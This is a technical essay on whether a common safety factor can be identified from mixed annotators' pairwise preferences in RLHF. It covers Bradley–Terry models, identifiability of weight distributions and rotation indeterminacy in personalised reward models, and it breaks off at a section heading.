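# Can a common safety factor be identified from heterogeneous human preference data?

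## What would it mean for people's preferences to share a safety factor?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' answers. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then tune it on good answers that people have written, and after that on pairwise comparisons, in which a person called an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as safety, politeness and tone are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and that most people find it easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal one.

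Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, which scores every response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. Errors and biases in the scores therefore affect the finished system's behaviour.

Standard practice is to pool all annotators' comparisons and fit one reward model to them. But annotators have different tastes, for example in how long or how blunt they like answers to be. Most of them plausibly share a concern for safety despite these differences, and a developer might hope to extract that concern from the data without the tastes. Whether this is possible depends on what the developer can infer from the choices and on what "share" means.

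### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses, and r(x,y) for the score of a response. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. Responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of preferring the first response. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

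With a single r for everybody, the only source of disagreement in the formula is chance. If 73 annotators in 100 pick the first response, the pooled model assumes that each of the 100 had a 73% chance of picking it. The same split would also arise if 73 of them would always pick it and the other 27 never would.

A good part of the real disagreement between annotators is noise. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The rest is systematic and comes from ambiguous texts, unclear instructions and stable traits of the annotators. One study in the survey found that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Preferences also depend on context. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement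 Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cautious answer that people may prefer in a safety-critical setting and dislike in casual conversation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some choices express no preference, because the annotator had none and had to answer anyway.

### A model of a mixed crowd

To separate safety from taste, the score has to depend on who is judging. A simple model gives annotator u the reward

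r_u(x,y) = a_u·S(x,y) + w_u·f(x,y).

Suppose the prompt x is "I missed two doses of my blood thinner. What should I do?" Response A tells the user to call a pharmacist or clinic before taking anything more, and lists the symptoms that require an ambulance. Response B gives a catch-up schedule for the next three days. A is safer, B is more useful to somebody who wants an answer now, and the two are equally short.

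The number S(x,y) is the safety of the response, which is the same for every annotator, say 1 for A and 0 for B. The list f(x,y) contains the other qualities that people care about, here usefulness (0 for A, 1 for B) and brevity (the same for both). S and the entries of f are latent factors, which a statistician cannot observe directly but infers from patterns in many judgements. The number a_u is the weight that annotator u puts on safety, and w_u is the list of that annotator's weights on the other qualities. The dot between w_u and f means multiplying each quality by its weight and adding the results.

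Suppose one annotator, Ana, gives safety a weight of 1 and usefulness a weight of 4. For her, A scores three points lower than B, so she picks A, the safer response, only 5% of the time. Another annotator, Ben, gives safety a weight of 2 and usefulness a weight of 1, and picks A 73% of the time. Ana cares about safety, but usefulness matters more to her, so it would be wrong to read her choices as indifference to safety.

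The weights also depend on how careful a person is. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply an annotator's whole reward by a reliability parameter, which is small for people whose choices follow their own reward only loosely. In the notation above, a careless annotator has small weights on everything. Two people can therefore agree on how much usefulness would justify a given loss of safety and still differ in a_u.

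One way to find out how much people care about safety is to ask them, but their answers may not match what guides their choices. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people in 75 countries and various language models, participants rated the importance of eight qualities on scales from 0 to 100 before talking to any model. They then held a median of six conversations in which they rated responses (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that the stated priorities did not correlate highly with the reasons participants later gave for their choices. It suggests that people may say they value safety and then attend to something else in the moment, that they may have found none of the responses safe, or that their conversations may never have touched on anything dangerous. In the last case, if two responses are equally safe, the term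 a_u·S cancels out of the comparison, and the choice carries no information about a_u, however much the person cares about safety.

### What unlimited data would reveal

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in economics, Lewbel (2018) asks whether unlimited data of the available kind would be enough to determine a parameter's value. This question comes before estimation because if two values of a parameter imply the same distribution of data, no estimator can distinguish between them.

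Lewbel gives the example of the economist Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that what looked like a demand curve for pig iron, oddly sloping upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More data on prices and quantities would have made the estimate of that curve more precise without correcting the mistake.

Estimation error is a different problem, and more data does reduce it. If the true chance of choosing A is 73%, a sample of 100 independent judgements will typically miss that figure by about four percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by less than half a point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the scores of A and B is identifiable, and its estimate also improves with more data. The scores themselves are not identifiable, because adding five to both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore note that pairwise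 data identify only differences in reward.

Choice data can leave much more than a constant in the rewards undetermined. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who attend only partly to what they value and who also have a default leaning towards one response in each pair. Observed log-odds of 1 in favour of A could then come from a reward difference of 3 and a leaning of −2, or from a reward difference of −1 and a leaning of +2. The paper proves that such leanings can make any set of rewards fit any set of choice probabilities. Identifying the rewards therefore requires an assumption or a different kind of data to restrict the leanings, and a larger neural network or more choices of the same kind would not help.

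An identifiable quantity may still be hard to estimate in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of choice models, emphasizes this distinction. In one of its simulations, doubling the number of choices under uncertainty cut the error in a parameter by 27%, close to the 29% predicted by the usual square-root rule. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as much data. So a failure to find a safety factor in a real dataset could mean either that the dataset was too small or that no amount of data would have been enough, and these problems need different remedies.

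### Four meanings of "common"

Liu and colleagues remark that the central difficulty with mixed annotators is deciding what to estimate. A "common safety factor" could mean at least four things.

1. Equal weight: a dimension that every annotator weights by the same amount. If the dimension is safety, a_u is one number a for everybody.
2. Common sign: a dimension that every annotator weights positively, though some care about it much more than others.
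3. Average reward: the reward obtained by averaging over the population, whatever goes into it.
4. Human concept: a dimension that matches what people mean by safety, whoever does or does not value it.

These are easy to confuse, but an example with three annotators is enough to distinguish them. Here are the weights of Ana, Ben and a third annotator, Chloe.

| Annotator | Safety | Usefulness | Brevity |
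|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Brevity is the only dimension that everyone weights equally, and it has nothing to do with safety. Everyone's weights on safety have the same sign, but so do their weights on usefulness and brevity. The average reward weights all three dimensions equally, so only a third of its weight is on safety. On the blood thinner question, it scores A and B equally, although Ben and Chloe both lean towards the safer response, A. If B were slightly more useful, the average reward would rank it first despite its greater risk.

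We can match the first column to the human concept of safety only because the table labels it. A fitted model's dimensions have no labels. One of them might rise with every disclaimer and every "please consult a professional", but a response full of such phrases can still recommend a fatal dose. Even when a dimension does match the concept, people's weights on it can differ in sign. If Ana found caution condescending and had a weight of −1, safety would no longer have a common sign, though it would still be the same concept and its average weight would still be positive.

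Published methods build in different meanings of "shared", and their terminology does not always make clear which one. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume a safety penalty identical for all users, which is the equal-weight meaning. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, and call the direction given by the population term "shared". That is much closer to the average reward, with people who supplied more comparisons counting for more. The same paper describes an earlier method, LoRe, that allows no negative weights. This imposes a common sign on every dimension in advance, so the model can represent someone who dislikes what another person likes only if it has a second dimension pointing the opposite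 way.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write each user's reward as a weighted sum of several base rewards. This is the closest formulation to the notation used here, but they don't set aside a base reward for safety. Matching a dimension to a human concept is a further step, and so far an unreliable one. Eldagla and colleagues compared their population direction with directions for named concepts, which they built from contrasting texts written by a language model. Switching to a different language model to write the texts moved the concept directions by more than the alignments they were trying to measure.

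Anyone who claims to have found a common safety factor, or to have shown that there is none, therefore has to say which of the four meanings they are using, because evidence for one may have no bearing on the other three.

### Averages and covariances

The most natural reading of "a value that everybody shares" is that everyone gives the value the same weight. Such a value produces no differences between people, so it is hard to find with the many statistical methods that rely on those differences to identify latent factors.

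The algebra is short. For a comparison c, write ΔS_c for the difference in safety between the two responses and Δf_c for their differences in the other qualities. If everyone has the same weight a on safety, annotator u's reward difference is a·ΔS_c + w_u·Δf_c. Average over annotators and the result is

a·ΔS_c + w̄·Δf_c,

where w̄ is the average of the taste weights. Safety is there, added to the average taste. Now take the covariance across annotators between two comparisons c and c′, which measures whether the people who favour the first response in one also tend to favour the first response in the other. It equals

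Δf_cᵀ·Σ_w·Δf_c′,

where Σ_w is the table of variances and covariances of the taste weights. The safety term has gone, because a constant does not vary. It would be gone just the same if a were a hundred times larger.

When people weight safety unequally, it appears in the covariances again, but in proportion to how much they disagree about its importance. In the crowd of three, each dimension has an average weight of 2, but the variance of the weights is 2 for usefulness, about 0.67 for safety and zero for brevity. An analyst who looked only at covariances would conclude that these people cared mainly about usefulness and would miss that they cared about brevity.

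Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, observe that ordinary factor analysis seldom models averages because researchers generally have little interest in them, but that in choice data the averages give the order of the options from most to least preferred. The two researchers asked 294 Spanish students to choose between seven compact cars in all 21 pairings. The averages put the Seat Ibiza first and the Citroën AX last. Two latent factors described how the students differed from one another, and the order of the averages hardly changed under a different model of those differences. General popularity was thus separate from individual taste, and only the averages could have shown what the students had in common.

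A related problem arises in language model research. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the numerical representation of each rejected response from that of the chosen one. It then assumed that these differences average to zero and looked for the directions in which they varied most. The differences vary across comparisons rather than annotators, so a value that everyone holds need not disappear, because some pairs differ greatly in safety and others not at all. With one of the two reward models tested, the leading direction was correct on 88.6% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 86.8% for a conventionally trained score.

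The covariances do not give the sign of a preference direction. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the difference z to −z but leaves the product z·zᵀ, from which the covariance matrix is computed, unchanged. Which response people preferred affects only the average, and centring the data removes that average. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of their directions are arbitrary and that both must be considered. Further comparisons are then needed to determine whether people prefer the safer end or the riskier one.

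### What a separate safety dimension would be for

A shared safety factor would be useful in practice because a developer could hold safety constant while changing everything else, for example when personalising a model. Shenfeld and colleagues can infer a new user's weights from 10 to 20 answers, and people preferred the resulting responses to the default responses of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. But if one of the inferred weights is a_u, a user who keeps choosing risky responses will end up with a system that gives less weight to safety. With S isolated, the developer could set a_u to a chosen value for everyone and fit only w_u.

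The other case is a new task. Lin and Brown give the example of driving, where it is easy to reward a vehicle for reaching its destination but hard to write down all the unstated rules about margins and aggression. If a crowd's earlier preferences contained those rules in a form that could be separated from what the crowd wanted in its old tasks, one could add only the rules to the new reward.

Each meaning of "common" would fail differently here. If a developer froze the average reward of Ana, Ben and Chloe and called it safety, a tutoring system for children would inherit their liking for short answers, even though tutoring children calls for patience. A dimension with a common sign avoids that problem, provided it really is safety, but leaves open how strongly to apply it. Ana's weight is 1 and Chloe's is 3, and no number of comparisons can determine whose weight the tutor ought to use.

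## How much can pairwise choices reveal about a crowd's values?

### One annotator

Suppose Ben answers every comparison a developer can devise, each enough times that the developer knows his choice probabilities exactly. The developer still won't know whether Ben finds any of the responses acceptable.

Only score differences affect Ben's choices, and the two responses in a comparison always answer the same prompt. If the scores r(x,y) fit his choices, so do r(x,y) + g(x), where g can add a different amount for each prompt. On the blood thinner question, Ben's score for the safer response, A, is one point higher than his score for B. The scores could be 11 and 10 if he would be content with either response, or −10 and −11 if he thinks a chatbot should send neither.

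A reward model can therefore rank the responses to a prompt by safety without setting a threshold between safe and unsafe. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also cannot determine whether the worst answer to a cooking question is safer than the best answer to a question about explosives. Liu and colleagues recommend either fixing the zero point by convention or using the scores only for the comparisons and rankings they imply. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the rewards that fit the feedback equally well the "feasible set". More comparisons of the same kind would not remove any choice of g from that set, but asking Ben whether a response is acceptable at all would remove some.

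The unit of the scores is arbitrary too. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry formula is to imagine that an annotator adds a random error to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are σ of the score difference. Doubling every score and error would leave every choice the same, so the choices alone can't determine the scale. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an economics working paper, notes that the assumption about the errors sets it.

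The shape of the curve is also a modelling choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) allows any non-decreasing function from score differences to probabilities and treats σ as one widely used option. Under σ, choice probabilities of 73% and 95% correspond to leads of 1 and 3 points. Under a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, they correspond to leads of about 0.62 and 1.67. The order is the same, but the second lead is about 2.7 times the first rather than three times.

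Careless choosing shrinks all of a person's weights, so Chloe's safety weight of 3 and Ana's of 1 don't show that Chloe cares three times as much about safety. She may care exactly as much as Ana and choose with a third of the noise. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that alignment datasets don't record the strength of a preference, and that the usual training objectives assume one strength for everybody. One possible meaning of a common safety factor is that everyone gives safety the same weight, but this is a claim about safety relative to each person's noise. The claim that everyone's safety weight has the same sign avoids this problem, because changing the unit can't make a positive weight negative.

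### A crowd that cancels out

If many annotators each make a single comparison and nobody records who they are, the data encode only the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that a person will prefer the first response to the second. This is true whatever model the developer assumes (*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026). Can we recover the distribution of people's values from these probabilities?

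Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, answer this for linear rewards. They assume a known list of features for each response and give each annotator a list of weights β, so that β contains both a_u and w_u from the earlier notation. Let Δ be the list of feature differences between two responses, and p(β) the density of annotators with weights β. The share of the crowd that picks the first response is then

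P(Δ) = ∫ σ(β·Δ) p(β) dβ.

If half the crowd has weights β and the other half has −β, the share picking the first response is ½σ(β·Δ) + ½σ(−β·Δ) = ½ for every pair, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so β cannot be identified from these shares.

If half the annotators give brevity a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of −3, a response that is one unit shorter wins 95% of the time with the first half and 5% with the second, which averages to 50%. Weights of 10 and −10 would also average to 50%, as would a crowd that didn't care about length. Adding more annotators would not make these crowds distinguishable, so the distribution of weights is not identifiable.

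*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a single question without assuming any features or scores. An even split could come from random choices, from two camps with fixed views, or from people who have no preference but must answer. These cases call for different treatment. A developer might average out the randomness, build a separate model for each camp, and ask the undecided people a better question.

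A reward model fitted to the pooled choices of opposed groups can look accurate overall but predict each group's choices poorly. An ICML 2026 position paper, *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, simulates two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The pooled model's weights fall to nearly zero. Its mean squared error is 0.008 against the crowd's overall choices but 0.06 to 0.07 against the choices within each subgroup. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points in the predicted probabilities. As the simulated subgroups go from almost identical to very different, the ratio of within-group to overall error rises from 1.08 to 4.32.

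These errors don't by themselves show a failure of identification, because a single set of weights would fit two opposed groups badly even if every comparison had a group label. But the simulation does show that a good overall fit is no evidence of a good fit to any particular person. The position paper asks researchers who claim to serve diverse users to disclose which subgroups the data contain, what the model infers about preferences within each, how much the data leave unidentified, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

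### Three responses instead of two

One remedy is to show each annotator three responses and ask for the best. Suppose one response is a unit shorter than the other two. In the crowd that is split over brevity, with weights of 3 and −3, people who like brevity pick the shorter response 91% of the time and people who dislike it pick it 2% of the time, for an average of 47%. A crowd that didn't care about length would pick it 33% of the time. A single question with three options can therefore distinguish two crowds that gave identical answers to every pair.

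*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the economists' working paper, proves the general result that Chidambaram and colleagues rely on. The working paper's argument starts from options with almost identical features and is based on how the probability of choosing one of them changes as its features change. The slope of the probability curve at zero gives the average weight, the curvature gives the average squared weight, and higher derivatives give the averages of higher powers.

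With two options, the curve is σ, which is symmetric around its midpoint. Its even-order derivatives, including its curvature, are therefore zero there, so the average of the squared weights drops out. With three options, the curve is e^t/(2 + e^t), which has a value of 1/3 and a curvature of 2/27 at t = 0. None of its derivatives is zero there, so the averages of all powers of the weights can be calculated. Under the right conditions, these averages determine the whole distribution.

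The theorem has four conditions.

- **No extreme tails.** The averages of higher and higher powers of the weights must not grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, as does any distribution confined to a known bounded range. The log-normal, with its long upper tail, does not.
- **Continuous variation in the features.** The options' features must be able to vary by small amounts in every direction around zero. The range can be tiny, but a safety label that is either 0 or 1 is not enough. Bajari and colleagues say that nobody had yet explored identifying a distribution of weights on discrete features in such a model.
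- **Independence.** An annotator's weights must be unrelated to the features of the responses that person sees. The condition fails if, say, cautious people ask about different things, because then the prompts are confounded with the tastes.
- **At least three options.**

The model also assumes that the features are known and that the noise is exactly logistic. The second assumption makes it possible to recover the whole distribution from tiny variations in the features.

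According to the working paper, the estimation problem may also be ill-posed, meaning a very small change in the choice probabilities can correspond to a large change in the inferred distribution. High-order derivatives near zero are hard to measure from noisy answers.

Three responses per ranking can be too few when the features are unknown. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers k groups of annotators, each with its own scores for the responses, and adapts an earlier proof that some mixtures of k groups cannot be identified from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses. Rankings of three are therefore not enough to identify every mixture of two groups.

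In the paper's example, half of one crowd ranks four responses 1, 2, 3, 4, and the other half ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. In a second crowd, the halves rank them 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. If any one response is removed, both crowds produce the same rankings of the remaining three. The crowds differ only in whether the people who put 1 above 2 also put 3 above 4, which can't be determined without seeing all four responses. In the paper's synthetic test, a mixture model trained on pairs assigned rankings to groups no better than chance when there were three or four groups, while longer rankings made the groups recoverable.

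This is consistent with the economists' theorem. With known features, researchers can pool one person's choice among three responses to a prompt with another person's choice among three responses to a different prompt, because both choices depend on weights on the same features. Without known features, the scores in one comparison give no information about the scores in another.

### Several answers from one person

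The other remedy is to keep asking the same people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a person's choice equal β·Δ, so each comparison gives one linear equation in that person's weights. Suppose the developer learns Ana's log-odds for three comparisons:

- A response that is one unit safer and one unit less useful than its rival has log-odds of −3, so safety − usefulness = −3.
- A response that is one unit more useful and one unit shorter has log-odds of 6, so usefulness + brevity = 6.
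- A response that is one unit safer and one unit longer has log-odds of −1, so safety − brevity = −1.

The only solution is Ana's original weights: 1 on safety, 4 on usefulness and 2 on brevity. The solution is unique only because the comparisons are varied enough. If the response in the last comparison had been safer and shorter instead of safer and longer, its feature differences would have been the sum of those in the first two comparisons, and its equation would have added no information.

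Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this works for any number of features, provided there are as many independent comparisons as features. That can mean thousands of comparisons per annotator, because reward models commonly use a language model's internal representation as their features, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 dimensions for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Even 4,096 comparisons would not be enough in practice, because each one reveals only Ana's choice, not her log-odds. Shenfeld and colleagues could use just 10 to 20 answers per user only because they had already reduced the features to a small number of base rewards.

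A developer can detect that people differ from two answers per person to the same question, without solving for each person's weights. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the lasting disagreement on a question can be calculated from two rates: how often two different people disagree, and how often one person's two independent answers disagree. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, the first rate minus the second equals half the variance in average answers between people.

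In the crowd split over brevity, two different annotators disagree half the time about a response that is one unit shorter, but one annotator asked twice changes their answer only 9% of the time. If everyone were choosing at random, both rates would be 50%. Repeating the question doesn't show which of the random choosers had no preference. To learn that, annotators need the option to abstain. The result also assumes that annotators make the choice afresh the second time. Someone who remembers and repeats their first answer will seem to hold a firmer view than they do.

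### A test with simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their theory on 990 short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on a personality trait. They invented three personalities with weights on five traits. P1 had (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 had the same weights with the signs reversed, and P3 had (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). P1 and P2 each made up 30% of the simulated users, and P3 made up 40%. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

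The EM-DPO algorithm receives no labels showing which personality made each choice. It alternates between estimating the probability that each user belongs to each group and training a separate language model for each group on the choices weighted by those probabilities. The table gives the percentage of each personality's held-out choices that the models predicted correctly.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
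|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, one choice from two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, one choice from three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| One model for everybody | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

With pairs, predictions for the two opposed personalities, P1 and P2, were close to guessing, as the theory implies. Even the 55% accuracy for P2 is slightly inflated, because the evaluation picks the trained model with the largest margin on each group's test data. Adding a third option to each choice raised accuracy by about seven points for P1 and about three for P2. It didn't help P3, who has no opposite in the crowd. For P3, the single pooled model was the most accurate of the methods that didn't use group labels.

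The gains support the theorem, but not very strongly. A choice from three phrases carries more information than a choice from two, so some improvement would be likely even without the change in identifiability. The remaining gap between these models and the ones that knew the true groups, 18 or 19 points for P1 and P2, shows that an identifiable distribution can still be poorly estimated.

### What one comparison each still reveals

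Most existing preference data consist of pairs, so it is worth working out exactly what gets lost. Write σ(t) as ½ + h(t). The function h satisfies h(−t) = −h(t), so in the integral for P(Δ) each β can be combined with its mirror image −β:

P(Δ) = ½ + ½ ∫ h(β·Δ) [p(β) − p(−β)] dβ.

The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of weights only through the difference between the densities at β and −β. Adding equal numbers of people at two opposite points, and removing equal numbers at two other opposite points, therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged.

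Suppose half the people in one crowd give safety a weight of 2 and the rest ignore it. In another crowd, three quarters give it a weight of 2 and a quarter give it −2, perhaps because they find caution patronizing. In both crowds, the share with weight 2 exceeds the share with weight −2 by a half, so both choose the safer response equally often in any pair that differs only in safety. When the difference is one unit, they choose it 69% of the time. A developer with one anonymous comparison per person can't tell whether half the crowd is indifferent to safety or a quarter is against it.

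The average weight on safety is 1 in both crowds, and pairwise choices can reveal this average if the safety feature is known and the noise is logistic. Under those conditions, the slope of P(Δ) at zero is a quarter of the average weight, so choices between very similar responses would be enough to estimate it. A pooled reward model doesn't compute this average, however. In a mixed crowd, its ranking is closer to Borda counting, which orders responses by how often they win.

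If the developer knows that everyone gives safety a positive weight, the second crowd is impossible. When β has a positive weight on safety, −β has a negative one, so no two people in the crowd can have exactly opposite weights. Wherever p(β) is positive, p(−β) is zero, and the difference between them is p(β). One comparison per person can therefore, in principle, reveal the whole distribution of weights.

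People may still have opposite tastes in everything else. Suppose everyone gives safety a weight of 1, while half give brevity a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. When two responses are equally safe, the crowd picks the shorter one half the time, as if it were indifferent to length. But when one response is both one unit safer and one unit shorter, the crowd picks it 61% of the time, whereas a crowd that was indifferent to length would pick it 73% of the time. The shared concern for safety therefore makes the disagreement about brevity detectable, provided that some comparisons vary both safety and length.

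The exact condition comes from *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009), which doesn't assume logistic noise. Each person's noise becomes one more entry in β, with its own unknown distribution, and the person picks the first option whenever the weighted sum is at least zero. Only the sign of the sum matters, so the length of β can't be recovered, and each person becomes a point on a sphere. A comparison cuts the sphere in half, and the choice probability is the share of the crowd on one side. Two opposite points always fall on different sides, so equal numbers of people at those points cancel.

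Gautier and Kitamura's condition, which they take from Ichimura and Thompson (1998), is that the whole crowd lies within some half of the sphere, meaning there is at least one combination of features that everyone weights positively. The analyst doesn't need to know which one, although economists often do because they can assume buyers dislike higher prices. The weights have to be strictly positive because people who ignore safety completely could still form mirror-image camps over brevity and cancel each other out.

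The condition is partly testable. If it holds, the differences p(β) − p(−β) add up to one over the right half of the sphere, because everyone's weights lie in that half and no one's lie in the opposite half. They add up to zero if every person in the crowd is matched by another with exactly opposite weights. A total below one for every possible half would show that there is no value everyone weights positively. If some half had a total of one, that would show such a value exists, but not that it is safety, since it could just be a preference for grammatical sentences.

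Without the logistic assumption, Gautier and Kitamura need feature differences that range over all real numbers, which excludes yes-or-no features and bounded scales. Some pairs of responses would have to differ so much in safety that the difference could outweigh any other taste. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) explores ways to relax this kind of requirement. With logistic noise and weights in a known bounded range, small continuous variation is again enough, because the averages of odd powers determine p(β) − p(−β), and the sign condition then recovers p from that difference.

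All of these recovery results for pairs start from features that have already been measured. In Gautier and Kitamura's setting, the economist has a column of prices and assumes that its weight is negative. A typical preference dataset contains prompts, responses and choices, with no column for safety. The developer can't apply the assumption that everyone weights safety positively to such data without a way to measure S(x,y). If S has to be inferred from the choices, the results above don't show which inferred dimension the assumption applies to.

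## Why can a fitted safety axis be rotated without changing any prediction?

### One table, many sets of axes

Suppose a developer has no measure of safety and has to infer both the latent factors and the annotators' weights from the choices. To make this as easy as possible, suppose the choices also reveal every annotator's exact log-odds for every comparison. Put these in a table L, with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison. In the model of a mixed crowd, L is the product of two smaller tables:

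L = W·D.

A row of W contains one annotator's weights on K latent factors, and a column of D contains the differences between two responses on those factors. Now take any invertible K-by-K matrix R, which is a matrix whose effect can be undone by another matrix, R⁻¹. Multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing, so

L = W·D = (W·R⁻¹)·(R·D).

The new tables contain different weights and factors, but their product is still L, so every choice probability stays the same. Statisticians call this rotation indeterminacy, although R can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them.

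Three more hypothetical annotators, Dev, Elena and Farid, care only about safety and helpfulness. In one comparison, the first response is one unit safer and one unit less helpful than the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a first axis of (safety + helpfulness)/√2 and a second of (helpfulness − safety)/√2. The responses differ by 0 on the first new axis and by −1.41 on the second.

| Annotator | Weights on safety and helpfulness | Weights on the rotated axes | Log-odds from either pair |
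|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2, 1 | 2.12, −0.71 | 1 |
| Elena | 1, 2 | 2.12, 0.71 | −1 |
| Farid | 3, 0 | 2.12, −2.12 | 3 |

For Dev, the original axes give 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the rotated axes give 2.12 × 0 + (−0.71) × (−1.41) = 1. The two sets of axes also give the same result for every other comparison.

On the rotated axes, all three annotators put the same weight on the first factor, which is the sum of safety and helpfulness. These weights are equal only because each person's separate weights on safety and helpfulness add up to 3. A developer looking for a value that everyone weights equally might mistake this sum for safety, although the annotators' weights on safety itself are 2, 1 and 3. In a real crowd the totals would vary, but an axis like this one could still have nearly equal weights if people who care more about safety tend to care less about helpfulness.

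The mistake would matter if the developer fixed the first weight at 2.12 for everybody, to protect safety, and personalised only the second. For a new user with a second weight of 2.12, the system would put a weight of 3 on helpfulness and 0 on safety. With a second weight of 3.54, the weight on safety would be −1, and the system would score the riskier of two equally helpful responses higher.

Rotation can also change the signs of the weights. None of the original weights is negative, but Dev's and Elena's weights have opposite signs on the second rotated axis. The average reward stays the same because it depends only on the column averages of L.

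### How personalised reward models choose their axes

Shenfeld and colleagues encountered this problem with PReF, which infers a user's weights on several base rewards. In their experiments, either the weights or the base rewards tended to become very large, which hurt performance. They traced this to the freedom to insert any invertible R, and penalized the sum of each user's squared weights.

The penalty discourages extreme weights, but it doesn't determine the direction of the axes. The sum of squares is the squared length of an arrow, and rotation doesn't change an arrow's length. Dev's weights have a sum of squares of 5 on either pair of axes, and the total for the three annotators is 19 on both. The penalty doesn't fix the scale by itself either. Halving all the weights and doubling all the base rewards would lower the penalty without changing any prediction, so something else in the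 training has to stop the weights from shrinking.

PReF starts training from a singular value decomposition of the recorded choices, a standard way to approximate a table by a product of smaller ones. Shenfeld and colleagues chose this because training from random starting points was unstable. Since rotating the axes changes neither the fit nor the penalty, the final axes depend partly on where training began.

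This does little harm to PReF's main purpose, predicting what a user will prefer. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) distinguishes between identifying a model and identifying the result of a task. The result of a task is identified if every equivalent version of the model gives the same result. Predicting Dev's choices meets this condition, but holding Dev's "safety weight" constant while changing the other weight does not.

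*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies weights by base rewards, but it requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards. This rules out many choices of R but still leaves more than one. With base rewards B₁ = 3 × helpfulness and B₂ = 3 × safety, Dev's weights are ⅓ and ⅔, Elena's are ⅔ and ⅓, and Farid's are 0 and 1. Using Elena's and Farid's own rewards as the base rewards instead changes Dev's weights to ½ and ½ but leaves every user's reward unchanged.

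The sum-to-one rule also builds in a component common to all users. The last weight must be one minus the others, so with K base rewards,

w₁B₁ + … + w_K·B_K = B_K + w₁(B₁ − B_K) + … + w_(K−1)·(B_(K−1) − B_K).

B_K now appears in everyone's reward with a weight of one. For Dev, Elena and Farid, this gives 3 × safety plus an amount of (helpfulness − safety) that varies by person, which makes them appear to care equally about safety. Listing the base rewards in the other order leaves each person's reward unchanged but writes it as 3 × helpfulness plus a varying amount of (safety − helpfulness), so they appear to care equally about helpfulness instead.

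A common component in a model like LoRe is not evidence of a shared value, because one appears even when people have nothing in common. For example, half of the annotators split over brevity give it a weight of 3, and the other half give it −3. LoRe can represent them with two base rewards, 3 × brevity and −3 × brevity, where each person puts all their weight on one of the two. If we treat −3 × brevity as the common component, we describe everyone as sharing a dislike of brevity, and the half who like it as departing from that by 6 × brevity.

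### Looking for streaks in the data

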